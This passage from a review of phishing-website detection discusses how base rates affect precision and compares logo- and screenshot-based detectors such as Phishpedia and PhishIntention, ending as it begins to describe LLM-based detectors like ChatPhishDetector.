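*F* = *R*·*r*·(1 − *p*) / [*p*·(1 − *r*)]

The next table keeps AZProtect's recall and shows how rarely a detector could afford to flag a legitimate page.

| Desired precision | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 0.01% |
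|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 110 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 980 | 1 in 9,800 | 1 in 98,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |

AZProtect wrongly flagged one legitimate site in 29, while Marchal and colleagues' classifier wrongly flagged about one legitimate English-language page in 2,000. With its recall of 95.8%, the second classifier would have a precision of 95% if 1% of pages were phishing, and 66% if 0.1% were.

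Improving recall can't make up for a high false positive rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, catching every fake site would have raised AZProtect's precision only from 2.5% to 2.8%.

Rates this low are also hard to measure. If a detector flags none of *n* legitimate test pages, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To show that a detector flags fewer than one legitimate page in 9,800, researchers would need to test it on almost 30,000 legitimate pages without a false alarm. Many published test sets contain only a few thousand.

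### PhreshPhish's tests at different base rates

Dalton and colleagues note that three recent detectors, Phishpedia, ChatPhishDetector and PhishAgent, were tested on sets that were half phishing. They argue that unrealistic base rates explain most of the field's strong results. To measure the effect, they built 975 test sets as part of PhreshPhish, which they released in July 2025 and have since extended with pages collected up to December 2025.

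The sets have base rates of 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%. Each combines the same legitimate pages with a different random selection of phishing pages. At 0.05%, a set contains so few phishing pages that the results vary widely between sets, so the researchers averaged the results over 586 sets. At 5%, five sets were enough. They also used the full benchmark, which is 24% phishing.

They compared four models. The first was a linear classifier and the second a small neural network, both of which used short character sequences and measurements of the address and page code. The third was GTE, a BERT-family language model that they trained further on the addresses and code of the training pages. The fourth was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model that they used "zero-shot", with instructions but no labelled examples.

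For each model, the table gives the average precision at the threshold where the model catches 90% of the phishing pages.

| Model | 24% | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 89.6% | 59.5% | 21.9% | 12.2% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Small neural network | 90.5% | 61.4% | 23.4% | 13.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| GTE | 97.5% | 85.8% | 54.3% | 37.4% | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.5% | 78.6% | 41.5% | 26.1% | 7.2% | 3.9% |

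GTE was the best model at every base rate, but when only 0.05% of pages were phishing, more than nine in ten of its alarms were false. The relative differences between models grow as phishing gets rarer. GTE's precision is only eight points higher than the linear classifier's at a base rate of 24%, but six times as high at 0.05%, so its extra computing time may be easier to justify when phishing is rare.

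These results mostly agree with Bayes' rule. GTE's precision at a base rate of 24% implies a false positive rate of about 0.74%. At that false positive rate, Bayes' rule predicts a precision of 55% at a base rate of 1%, close to the measured 54.3%. At a base rate of 0.05%, it predicts 5.7%, clearly below the measured 8.9%, probably because the measured figures are averages over many small samples. In some samples, all the phishing pages happen to be easy to detect, and the very high precision on those samples raises the average.

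Precision depends heavily on the choice of 90% recall. On the full benchmark, a threshold of 0.7 gave GTE a recall of 80.3% and a precision of 99.6%, which implies a false positive rate of about 0.1%. At that threshold, the formula gives a precision of nearly 90% at a base rate of 1% and roughly 28% at 0.05%. A browser maker willing to miss one phishing page in five instead of one in ten could avoid most of the false alarms.

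Dalton and colleagues also report average precision, which averages precision over the whole range of recall. At a base rate of 0.05%, GTE scores 0.61, the linear classifier 0.22 and Gemini 0.10. Gemini did better than the linear classifier at 90% recall, so it must have done worse at lower recall. A stricter threshold would probably help Gemini much less than GTE.

The benchmark is deliberately hard, which lowers all these scores. Dalton and colleagues randomly removed some of the "easy" phishing pages, which their own trained models had confidently classified correctly, but removed no easy legitimate pages. With fewer easy phishing pages, recall is lower at any given threshold, so a model needs a lower threshold to catch 90% of the remaining phishing pages and then flags more legitimate ones. Dalton and colleagues also added about 1,000 genuine pages of companies that phishers often imitate,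 which a classifier may easily mistake for phishing. Precision falls from left to right in the table because of the base rate, but the percentages would be higher on an unfiltered sample of phishing pages.

### When the false positive rate changes too

All these calculations assume that a classifier's recall and false positive rate stay the same outside the test. *Prevalence Determines Precision* treats these two rates as the part of a result that carries over from one collection to another. That holds if only the proportion of fake pages changes, but the false positive rate can also change if the legitimate pages are of a different kind.

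*CyberCane* (2026), a paper on phishing emails, gives the example of a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day and might set a limit of 100 false alarms, a false positive rate of 1%. Classifiers with thresholds chosen in advance could produce roughly 2,000 false alarms a day on the hospital's own mail. If 1% of all emails were phishing and the classifier caught 90% of them, that increase would cut precision from 48% to about 4%.

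The classifiers in this example could still separate phishing from legitimate mail well if someone chose the threshold using mail from where they would be used. Their scores had shifted, so the old threshold no longer gave the intended error rate. This is a reason for caution about the PhreshPhish figures too, since the threshold that gives exactly 90% recall on a test set is known only after the test. An organisation could recalibrate its threshold fairly easily, because most of its traffic is legitimate and it can count alarms. Measuring recall would be harder, because the organisation would need a good supply of recent phishing pages.

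### How rare fake pages are

How rare fake pages are depends partly on what counts as fake. Abbasi and colleagues began their 2010 paper with an estimate that nearly 20% of the web was fake. They also cited a study of 105 million pages that put the share at 70% for ".biz" addresses and 35% for ".us". If one page in five were trying to defraud visitors, about 87% of AZProtect's alarms would be correct.

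But these estimates include web spam, meaning pages made to mislead search engines. A page stuffed with popular search terms may be worthless without stealing anything from its visitors. Abbasi and colleagues distinguish web spam from sites that attack users, and their detector, AZProtect, is meant only for sites that attack users. The 20% figure is therefore weak evidence of the base rate AZProtect would face.

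The base rate also depends on whether one counts pages that exist or pages that people open. A browser's detector only checks pages that someone opens, so its relevant base rate is the share of page visits that go to phishing pages.

Google's Safe Browsing service supplies the blocklist for several browsers. *1 billion google safe browsing users* (2013), a post on a blog about Google, quotes the company as saying that about a billion people used the service and that its warnings helped protect tens of millions of them every week. By those figures, at least one in a hundred users saw a warning in a given week.

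The share of page visits is much smaller. Google has also reported more than 5 million warnings a day, or about one for every 200 people when spread over a billion users. If each person opened 100 pages a day, an illustrative figure, about one page in 20,000 (0.005%) would have triggered a warning.

This is a very rough estimate. The warnings cover malware as well as phishing, which makes the estimate too high for phishing alone, but they leave out fraudulent pages that are not on the blocklist. Even if Safe Browsing missed nine out of ten fraudulent pages, the true share would be about 0.05%, the lowest base rate in PhreshPhish. The published figures are also old, and browsing habits and fraudsters' methods have both changed.

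The figure for searches is higher. According to The Internet Patrol, a consumer technology site, about 12 to 14 million of Google's three billion daily searches, or between 0.4% and 0.5%, led to a Safe Browsing warning. Softpedia's *Google's Safe Browsing Issues Some 14 Million Malware Warnings Each Day* gives the same number of warnings. A search usually returns several results, so the share of individual results with a warning was lower.

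The base rate can also be much higher if something other than the detector has already picked out suspicious pages. In the email test of CANTINA, about 0.75% of the links led to phishing pages, and in Bitaab and colleagues' live test on r/Scams, about 87% of the sites were fraudulent. The next table shows how AZProtect would perform in each setting if its recall and false positive rate stayed the same.

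| What the detector examines | Approximate base rate | Share of AZProtect's alarms that would be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that Reddit users ask about | 87% | 99% |
| Links in four colleagues' email | 0.75% | 16% |
| Pages that people open in a browser | 0.005% | 0.1% |

CANTINA's result in the email test was close to the middle row. About 21% of its alarms were correct, excluding links to spam sites.

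Dalton and colleagues agree that the base rate depends on where the pages come from and which other checks a system runs first. Their range of 0.05% to 5% seems reasonable for links in email or pages that have passed through an earlier filter. For a detector that examines every page in a browser, even 0.05% may be too high.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion alarms

Security researchers knew about this problem well before most phishing classifiers existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied Bayes' rule to programs that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring how rare something is when judging what a positive test means. In Axelsson's medical example, a test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests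 positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. It produces a million log records a day and has two break-ins a day, each affecting about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, of which two are break-ins, so the base rate is 0.002%.

A detector that catches every break-in and has a false positive rate of one in 100,000 raises about one false alarm a day, and two-thirds of its alarms are correct. If it catches only 70% of break-ins, that share falls to 58%, which is still tolerable. With a false positive rate of one in 1,000, a detector that catches every break-in raises 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are correct. Axelsson concluded that the false positive rate limits such a system's usefulness far more than the detection rate does.

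The argument also depends on how people react to false alarms. Axelsson assumed that a security officer could cope if half the alarms were false, but cited research on power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggesting that most operators would stop trusting the system before false alarms reached that level. Axelsson knew of no experiments on this question in computer security, so the 50% limit is an informed guess, although the calculation does not depend on it.

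The numbers depend on what counts as one event. If the detector judged single log records instead of groups of ten, the same false positive rate would produce ten times as many false alarms. Website detectors can similarly classify single pages or whole sites. AZProtect classifies whole sites, so one odd page on a large legitimate site need not trigger a warning. False positive rates per page and per site are therefore not directly comparable.

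### How the mix affects human judges

In a typical experiment on lying, people hear a series of statements and decide which are lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who made these judgments. On average, they were right 54% of the time, correctly classifying 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

The researchers Hee Sun Park and Timothy Levine proposed a simple model of how the mix of truths and lies affects such results. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, states it as follows:

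overall accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

Bond and DePaulo's figures give judges an overall accuracy of 54% when half the statements are lies. The same judges would score 59.6% if nine in ten statements were true, and 48.4%, worse than a coin toss, if nine in ten were lies. Their accuracy rises with the share of true statements even though their ability stays the same. Levine attributes this pattern to truth bias, people's tendency to assume that others are honest.

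The accuracy column in the AZProtect table follows from the same equation, with legitimate sites in place of truths and fake sites in place of lies. In both cases, an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the ratio of legitimate to fake sites, or of truths to lies.

The Park-Levine model is a weighted average of accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies, so it must hold if those two accuracies are fixed, but whether they are is an open question. Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the share of lies in three experiments with a total of 568 participants, reported in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*. Overall accuracy rose steadily with the share of truths, with an average correlation of 0.61. It made no difference whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched it.

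Whether conversation changes the effect of the base rate is part of a longer dispute. Interpersonal deception theory holds that people notice signs of deceit. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, a reply to the theory's defender Burgoon, argues that truth bias makes people insensitive to these signs, so the base rate affects accuracy in conversation too.

Experiments on phishing emails have often used equal numbers of phishing and legitimate messages, partly for practical reasons. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load in the Recognition of Phishing Emails* lists its equal mix as a limitation but explains that a realistic mix would require participants to judge many more emails. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data, describes even splits as ubiquitous in lie-detection studies too.

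When phishing is rare, people can be accurate overall and still raise mostly false alarms, as classifiers can. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), participants correctly classified 88.8% of legitimate emails and 74.7% of phishing emails, for an overall accuracy of 82.1%. If only 1% of the emails had been phishing, the same rates would have given an accuracy of 88.7%. But because participants labelled 11.2% of legitimate emails as phishing, only about 6% of their alarms would have been correct.

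People may also become worse at spotting phishing when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes evidence of it among radiologists and airport security staff, who miss a larger share of targets when few are present. Attempts to reduce the effect have had limited success. A program with a fixed threshold, by contrast, treats a given page the same way regardless of which pages it processed before.

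The evidence on phishing is mixed. *So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021) reports three experiments on how people sort emails. In one, participants were less able to distinguish phishing from legitimate emails when phishing was rare. Phishing detection was close to chance in all three, which leaves limited room to measure a further decline.

The master's thesis *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection* (Wei, 2023) tried to replicate earlier reports that people miss a larger share of phishing emails when they are rare. Each group of participants judged real emails, of which 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% were phishing. The groups did not differ significantly in miss rate, ability to tell phishing from legitimate emails, or general readiness to call an email phishing. This is weak evidence against the effect, because someone who sees 300 emails at a rate of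 1% has only three chances to miss a phishing email, so a study would need many participants to measure that group's miss rate accurately.

If the effect is real, an automatic filter that removes most phishing emails may make people more likely to fall for the remaining ones, because those become rarer. The filter would still reduce the total number of successful attacks unless people's miss rate rose enough to cancel out its benefit.

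### Making a low-precision detector useful

A classifier with low precision at the true base rate can still be useful. One remedy is to run it selectively. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) suggest limiting checks to moments when someone is about to make a high-value decision, because attacks make up a larger share of those moments than of all interactions. They discuss fraudsters who imitate other people in video and voice calls, but the idea applies equally to websites.

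Suppose a browser checked only pages that ask for a password. In a hypothetical million page visits, 1,000 are to fake pages, a base rate of 0.1%. If 950 of those pages and 2% of the legitimate ones had a password field, the detector would examine 950 fake and 19,980 legitimate pages, a base rate of 4.5%. With AZProtect's error rates, its precision would be 55% instead of 2.5%, and false alarms would fall from about 35,000 to about 700.

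This calculation assumes that the false positive rate stays the same. But genuine login pages look more like phishing pages than news articles do, so the detector would probably flag more than 3.5% of them. The filter would also miss concocted shops that take payment without asking for a password.

Another option is to run a second check on pages that the first detector flags. If two detectors have AZProtect's error rates and make their mistakes independently, each alarm multiplies the odds that a page is fake by 26. At a base rate of 1%, precision rises from 21% after the first alarm to 87% after both, while recall falls from 91% to 84%. At 0.1%, precision rises from 2.5% to 41%. The second check can be slow or expensive, since it runs on only a small share of pages.

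The gain depends on the two detectors making different mistakes. If both treat new domains as suspicious, both may flag a newly opened legitimate shop, and the second adds little information. Checking registration records or comparing the page with the real brand's site would probably add more than running another classifier on the same page text. Erbacher argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers should analyse false positives as closely as true positives. Such an analysis could show whether two detectors' errors overlap.

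The second check can also be a person, as when Google reviews popular pages before blocking them. But when precision is 2.5%, a reviewer sees about 38 legitimate pages for every fake one. If the low-prevalence effect extends to this task, that imbalance would lead the reviewer to dismiss some correct alarms.

Whether an alarm is worthwhile also depends on costs. If a correct alarm prevents a loss of *B* and a false one costs *C*, alarms with precision *p* do more good than harm when

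*p*·*B* > (1 − *p*)·*C*, or *B*/*C* > (1 − *p*)/*p*

At a precision of 2.5%, warnings are worthwhile only if preventing one fraud outweighs about 38 false alarms. That may be true of a brief request to check the address before a large bank transfer, but hardly of a full-page block on an ordinary shop. Ho and colleagues make a similar comparison for a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of honest calls. If one call in 1,000 is an attack, the defence raises about eleven false alarms for every attack it stops. They think this could be acceptable if the defence triggers a callback before a large transfer, but much less so if it blocks routine calls.

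*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same trade-off for the kind of alarm Axelsson studied. Acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring them all makes the detector pointless, so the paper proposes policies that set how long to wait before acting. Waiting suits a system administrator who can watch a suspicious user for a while, but it helps less with a phishing page, where the victim may type in a password within seconds.

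The simple cost formula also treats each alarm separately, although every false alarm can lower the benefit *B* of later warnings. Even correct warnings may have little effect. Abbasi and colleagues cite a study in which users explained away toolbar warnings if the page looked legitimate, as convincing phishing pages usually do.

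## Tests of detectors that compare a page with the brand it imitates

Brand-comparison detectors flag a page that looks like a known company's but isn't on one of that company's domains. Unlike the classifiers in the earlier sections, they don't treat a new domain or a password field as a sign of phishing. A shop that opened last week should therefore not trigger a false alarm unless its site looks like a well-known company's.

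CANTINA was an early attempt to compare a page with the brand it imitates using text. It searched Google for the page's most characteristic words. Newer systems mostly compare images, because a phisher can write a page's code in many ways but the page still has to look like the real one to the victim.

### How the comparison works

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Phishpedia*, describe a detector that is typical of the logo-based kind. It works as follows:

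1. An automated browser opens the page and takes a screenshot.
2. A neural network trained to find objects in images marks the likely logos and gives each a confidence score. The program treats the highest-scoring one as the page's own logo.
3. A second network converts this logo into a list of 2,048 numbers. Logos that look alike get similar lists.
4. The program compares this list with the lists for all the logos in its reference list of brands. If the best similarity is above a threshold of 0.83, it concludes that the page presents itself as that brand.
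5. It checks the page's domain against the brand's known domains. If the domain isn't among them, it raises an alarm that names the brand.

The measure in step 4 is cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers **a** and **b**, it is

similarity = **a** · **b** / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

For example, a fake page at `account-check.example` might imitate an invented bank, Northbank. If the detector converted each logo into only two numbers, the logo on the page might become (3, 4), Northbank's logo in the reference list (4, 3), and another bank's logo (5, 0). The page's logo would then have a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96 to Northbank's and 15/25 = 0.6 to the other bank's, with only Northbank's above the threshold. Because the page's domain doesn't match Northbank's listed domain, `northbank.example`, the detector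 would raise an alarm.

Northbank's real login page has the same logo, but its domain is on the list, so it passes. A page whose logo matches none on the list also passes, whether it belongs to a legitimate florist or imitates a bank that isn't on the list.

### VisualPhishNet and whole screenshots

Early visual detectors looked for near-copies of particular pages, so a phishing page with a new background or layout could escape them. Abdelnabi, Krombholz and Fritz (2019), in *VisualPhishNet*, tried to recognise the general look of a site instead. They collected 9,363 screenshots from 155 websites that phishers often imitate, and trained a neural network on groups of three: a screenshot, another from the same site, and one from a different site. For each group, training tries to reduce the loss

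max(*d*²(same site) − *d*²(different site) + *α*, 0)

where *d* is the distance between the network's outputs for two screenshots and *α* is a margin, set to 2.2. If the squared distances are 1 for the same site and 2 for the other site, the loss is 1.2, and training adjusts the network to move the two sites apart. If the other site is already at 4, the loss is zero and nothing changes.

VisualPhishNet matched 81% of the test phishing pages to the site they imitated, compared with 51% for a standard image-recognition network without VisualPhishNet's training. Its AUC was 0.988. At one threshold, it caught about 93% of phishing pages and wrongly flagged about 4% of legitimate ones. The test was fairly small, with roughly 700 phishing pages and 683 legitimate screenshots.

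Abdelnabi and colleagues trained VisualPhishNet partly on phishing pages, using 40% of the 1,195 they had collected. When they cut this share to 20%, correct matches fell to 74%, mostly because of crude fakes that look little like the real site.

Comparing whole screenshots can also mislead a detector because many login pages look alike. In *Inferring Phishing Intention via Webpage Appearance and Dynamics* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2022), VisualPhishNet matched AT&T's login page with PayPal's but failed to match a fake PayPal page with a different design.

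### Phishpedia and logos

Logos change less often than page designs, and when Lin and colleagues checked 5,000 phishing pages by hand, they found only 70 without a logo. Their reference list held several logos and domains for each of 181 brands, which accounted for 99.1% of the phishing pages they had collected. They trained Phishpedia's two networks on screenshots of legitimate sites and a public collection of logos, without any phishing pages.

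In a test on 29,496 phishing pages and 29,951 pages from popular legitimate sites, Phishpedia's recall was 87.1% and its precision was 98.2%. When it detected a phishing page, it identified the right brand 99.2% of the time. These figures imply a false positive rate of about 1.6%. At that rate, precision would fall to about 36% if only 1% of pages were phishing.

But Phishpedia did far better than this in a field test. For 30 days in autumn 2020, Lin and colleagues ran it on websites that had just received encryption certificates. It flagged 1,820 pages, of which 1,704 were phishing, a precision of 94%. A check of 1,500 addresses from the same pool found no phishing, so the base rate was probably below 0.2%. At that base rate, a false positive rate of 1.6% would give a precision of at most about 10%. Phishpedia's false positive rate must therefore have been much lower on these sites than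 in the laboratory, perhaps because an obscure new website is less likely than a popular one to display a famous logo.

Two feature classifiers did much worse than Phishpedia in the same field test. URLNet, which reads only the address, flagged about 422,000 pages, and StackModel, which also reads the page code, flagged about 328,000. Lin and colleagues checked the 1,000 pages that each tool ranked as most suspicious. Of these, 13 of URLNet's, 9 of StackModel's and 939 of Phishpedia's were phishing.

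StackModel had learned to treat little code and few mentions of a page's own domain as signs of phishing. Both features were common among the phishing pages it was trained on, but they are also common on small legitimate sites. Lin and colleagues had trained both classifiers with popular sites as the legitimate examples, and using more ordinary sites might have reduced the false alarms.

Most of Phishpedia's false alarms came from webmail login pages that still showed the hosting software's default logo. Others came from sites that displayed another company's logo, such as the Facebook logo on a "Log in with Facebook" button.

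### PhishIntention and requests for passwords

PhishIntention, built by Liu and colleagues, raises an alarm only if the page also asks for credentials, because a news site with a Facebook button, for example, doesn't usually ask for a Facebook password. One network determines whether the page asks for credentials from the screenshot and the positions of the logos, buttons and input fields. If it doesn't, the program clicks on up to three likely buttons and examines the pages that open. PhishIntention also compares the shapes of letters in logos, because Phishpedia sometimes confused text logos of similar style and colour.

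The extra check greatly reduced false alarms on the pages it was designed for. On 3,049 legitimate pages that displayed a well-known company's logo or linked to its service, Phishpedia raised false alarms for 45.5% and PhishIntention for 5.1%. On a more ordinary collection, PhishIntention's recall was 90.6% and Phishpedia's 85.8%, and both had a precision above 99%. But all the phishing pages in that collection asked for credentials directly. About 14% of those in the original Phishpedia collection did not, usually because they only linked to a login page.

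In a two-month field test that began in April 2021, the two detectors used the same list of 277 brands.

| Detector | Pages flagged | Phishing pages among them | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia | 3,104 | 2,071 | 1,033 | 67% |
| PhishIntention | 2,081 | 1,942 | 139 | 93% |

PhishIntention avoided 87% of Phishpedia's false alarms and found only 6% fewer phishing pages. Phishpedia's precision had dropped from the 94% measured in its own field test half a year earlier. The longer brand list may explain part of the drop, because each added logo increases the chance of an accidental match.

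### DynaPhish and a list that grows

All these detectors cover only the brands on their lists. In *Knowledge Expansion and Counterfactual Interaction for Reference-Based Phishing Detection*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) estimate that a fixed list can become 31% less complete within 15 days because phishing campaigns change so quickly. Their system, DynaPhish, works on top of a detector such as PhishIntention and adds new brands to the list as it encounters them.

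When a page's logo matches nothing on the list, DynaPhish first checks whether the page belongs to an established site. It searches Google for the page's title and domain, checks whether the domain is among the top results, and looks for evidence that the site has existed for a long time. Phishing pages rarely pass this check because they are short-lived and phishers don't usually want search engines to list them. If the page passes, DynaPhish adds its domain and logo to the list.

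If the page fails, DynaPhish uses a Google service to identify the brand from the logo, searches for that brand, and compares the logo with those on the top results. A match suggests that the page is imitating the matching site, so DynaPhish adds the real site to the list and the detector can raise an alarm. About 1.5% of phishing pages show no brand. For pages like these, DynaPhish enters made-up credentials and checks how the page responds. A real service should reject them, but a phishing page often cannot verify them.

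The researchers tested DynaPhish on 6,344 working phishing sites rebuilt from phishing kits, ready-made packages of files for setting up such sites. DynaPhish raised recall by 28% with little loss of precision, and the list grew from 274 entries to 4,177. In a month-long field study, existing detectors found on average nine times more phishing pages with DynaPhish.

### Seven detectors on 451,514 phishing pages

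The developers of each system had chosen their own test pages and brand lists, so their figures are hard to compare. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested seven detectors on the same pages with the same brands. Four were the systems described above. The other three were:

- EMD, a method from 2006 that compares the colours of two screenshots and where they appear
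- PhishZoo, a system from 2011 that looks for distinctive points of known logos in a screenshot
- Involution, a general image-recognition network that Ji and colleagues combined with Phishpedia's logo finder

The researchers started with 15.7 million phishing addresses reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group between July 2021 and July 2023. Their crawler could open 6.1 million of them. They grouped the screenshots by appearance, dropped groups of 20 or fewer, and labelled samples from the remaining groups by hand. They kept at most 1,000 pages from each group so that a few common designs wouldn't dominate the results. This left 451,514 pages imitating 270 brands, 110 of which were on the detectors' lists.

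To measure false alarms, they used 2,500 archived snapshots of 100 popular websites. The table shows the results with an updated reference list.

| Detector | Recall, listed brands | Recall, all brands | Right brand named when a page was caught (listed brands) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia | 88.0% | 70.5% | 96.7% | 16.2% |
| PhishZoo | 86.4% | 86.3% | 33.3% | 93.9% |
| Involution | 84.8% | 66.7% | 99.6% | 4.0% |
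| PhishIntention | 66.2% | 52.7% | 97.7% | 0% |
| VisualPhishNet | 40.6% | 41.3% | 66.0% | 13.5% |
| EMD | 31.3% | 30.3% | 22.9% | 26.4% |

PhishZoo's recall is meaningless because it flagged almost everything, including 94% of the legitimate snapshots.

DynaPhish was too slow and expensive to run on every page, so Ji and colleagues tested it on one page from each of the 4,190 groups. It caught 22% of these pages, while PhishIntention caught 49% and Phishpedia 57%. Like PhishIntention, it raised no false alarms. DynaPhish ignores search results with certain words in their titles, and this filter affected 44% of the pages.

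Most of the detectors did much worse than in their developers' tests. VisualPhishNet's recall fell from about 93% to 41%, and PhishIntention's from 91% to 53%. Phishpedia's recall for listed brands, 88%, was about the same as in its original test, but its false positive rate was about ten times as high. If 1% of pages were phishing, only about 4% of the pages Phishpedia flagged would be phishing, based on the new figures for all brands.

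The recall figures don't show what share of phishing visits a detector would stop, because the limit of 1,000 pages per group gives unusual designs more weight than they have in real traffic. The test also put PhishIntention and DynaPhish at a disadvantage, since both may need to interact with a live page and many of these pages had probably gone offline. The 2,500 legitimate snapshots came from only 100 websites, each captured 25 times, so a detector with no false alarms in the test could still have a false positive rate of up to about 3% of sites.

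### Why the detectors missed pages

About 31% of the phishing pages imitated brands that were not on the list, so a detector that works as intended should miss all of them. Yet Phishpedia caught 31% of these pages and VisualPhishNet caught 43%, a higher share than it caught of the pages that imitated listed brands. Ji and colleagues describe screenshot-based detectors as more resilient to unknown brands. A simpler explanation is that these detectors often matched the page with the wrong brand, which would also account for their many false alarms on legitimate sites.

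Outdated logos in the reference list were another major cause of missed phishing pages. Ji and colleagues added 103 logos to the list's 3,064, all for brands already on it. This raised Phishpedia's recall for listed brands from 74.5% to 88.0%, so it detected about 42,000 more phishing pages. PhishIntention improved by less than one percentage point.

The researchers also examined 6,000 pages that the detectors missed, all imitating brands on the detectors' lists, with 1,000 pages for each detector except DynaPhish. Among Phishpedia's misses, 19.4% had an outdated logo, 15.7% had a changed background behind the logo, and 8.8% had no logo at all. In another 26.4%, the logo looked much like the one on the list, and Phishpedia usually found it but scored its similarity below the threshold.

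Ji and colleagues suggest that phishers may have adjusted some of these logos to keep their scores just under the threshold. The evidence for this is weak, because every missed logo scores below the threshold by definition, and a phisher who copies a low-quality image may lower the score by accident.

PhishIntention's misses had a different pattern. In 377 of the 1,000, it had found a logo that looked right, but all except 28 of these pages failed a later check, such as the one for a credential request. The check that prevents so many false alarms therefore also appears to be a main reason for PhishIntention's lower recall.

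Changed layouts mostly affected the detectors that compare whole screenshots. It is hard to tell which part of a screenshot caused a miss, but many missed pages scored just below the detection threshold. For EMD, 93% of the missed pages had similarity scores from 0.90 to 0.94, and its threshold was 0.94. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but EMD already flagged a quarter of the legitimate snapshots.

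### What happened when logos were altered

To measure the effect of individual changes, Ji and colleagues took screenshots of the real login or home pages of 110 brands and altered the logos. They paired the altered screenshots with look-alike addresses to test Phishpedia and PhishIntention. They tested the other detectors only with the brands' real addresses, so those results don't show how many phishing pages the other detectors would catch.

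| Change to the logo | Caught by Phishpedia | Caught by PhishIntention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 23.9% |
| Rotated | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| Moved | 59.5% | 19.3% |
| Faint noise (five methods) | 58.8% | 21.0% |
| Upper or lower case changed | 35.6% | 11.1% |
| Different font | 34.7% | 13.2% |
| Blurred | 32.2% | 9.2% |
| Different colours | 17.9% | 12.3% |
| Removed | 11.4% | 0.8% |

Both detectors missed many pages even when the logo was unaltered. One reason is that their address check ignored part of the domain name, so some look-alike addresses passed as genuine. PhishIntention also found no request for credentials on some of the pages.

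Obvious changes, such as new colours, reduced detection more than faint noise designed to confuse a neural network. Lin and colleagues had protected Phishpedia against several standard noise attacks, which may be why the noise had less effect. Other researchers have used image generators to produce new variants of logos, with similar aims.

An altered logo helps a phisher only if visitors still trust the page. Ji and colleagues checked 500 of their altered images themselves but did not test them on users. A customer might overlook a different font but would probably be more suspicious of a bank page with no logo.

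### What a reference list can cover

Phishpedia doesn't learn from phishing pages, so it doesn't need fresh examples of them. Adding a brand takes only its logos and domains, so a regional bank, for example, could be added before anyone attacks it. Lin and colleagues tested how well Phishpedia handles added brands by training the logo network on 130 brands and then adding 51 others to the list. Phishpedia recognised 87.5% of the phishing pages that imitated the added brands, about the same as its overall recall.

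These detectors also give a reason for each alarm. A reviewer who reads that a page has Northbank's logo but is at `account-check.example` can confirm or reject the alarm in seconds, which is much harder when a classifier gives only a score of 0.88. The reviewer will probably also notice if the detector has confused two logos.

These detectors rely on a reference list, and someone has to add every new logo and every domain that a company uses. A missing domain causes a false alarm on the company's own site. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the list contained two of Santander's domains but not the one with the name "santanderbank", so the detectors could flag a genuine Santander page. On the real, unaltered pages of the 110 brands, Phishpedia raised eight false alarms and PhishIntention three.

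The method is also slow for a browser that has to check every page before the user types anything. Phishpedia takes about 0.2 seconds to analyse a screenshot, but loading the page and capturing the screenshot take almost two seconds. In Ji and colleagues' test, DynaPhish took 13 seconds per page because of its online searches. These delays matter less for a service that scans links in email or looks for new phishing pages to add to a blocklist.

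Even a complete and current list doesn't help against concocted sites, since they imitate no brand.

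## Tests of large language models as phishing detectors

Large language models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini, learn from vast collections of text, and often images, that include the names, logos and addresses of many companies. They can therefore compare a page with the brand it imitates without the reference list that Phishpedia needs. They can also recognise a fake prize draw or virus warning that copies no brand, and they don't have to be trained on phishing pages first.

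### From a page to a verdict

Koide, Fukushi and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Phishing Sites Using ChatGPT*, describe an early system of this kind, ChatPhishDetector. It works as follows:

1. An automated browser opens the address, follows any redirects, and saves the final address, the page code and a screenshot.
2. The program shortens the code, because a model can read only a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words) at once. It deletes scripts, comments and styling, then cuts pieces from the middle until the rest fits. The median legitimate page in the study had about 75,000 tokens of code, and the median phishing page about 8,000.
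3. The program sends the address, the shortened code and the screenshot to the model with a list of tasks. The model looks for manipulation, such as a false warning about the visitor's account, names the brand, and checks whether the address belongs to that brand.
4. The model gives its conclusion and reasons, then fills in fixed fields that the program can read. These include a risk score from 0 to 10 and two yes-or-no answers: whether the page is phishing and whether its domain is suspicious. A yes to either counts as an alarm.

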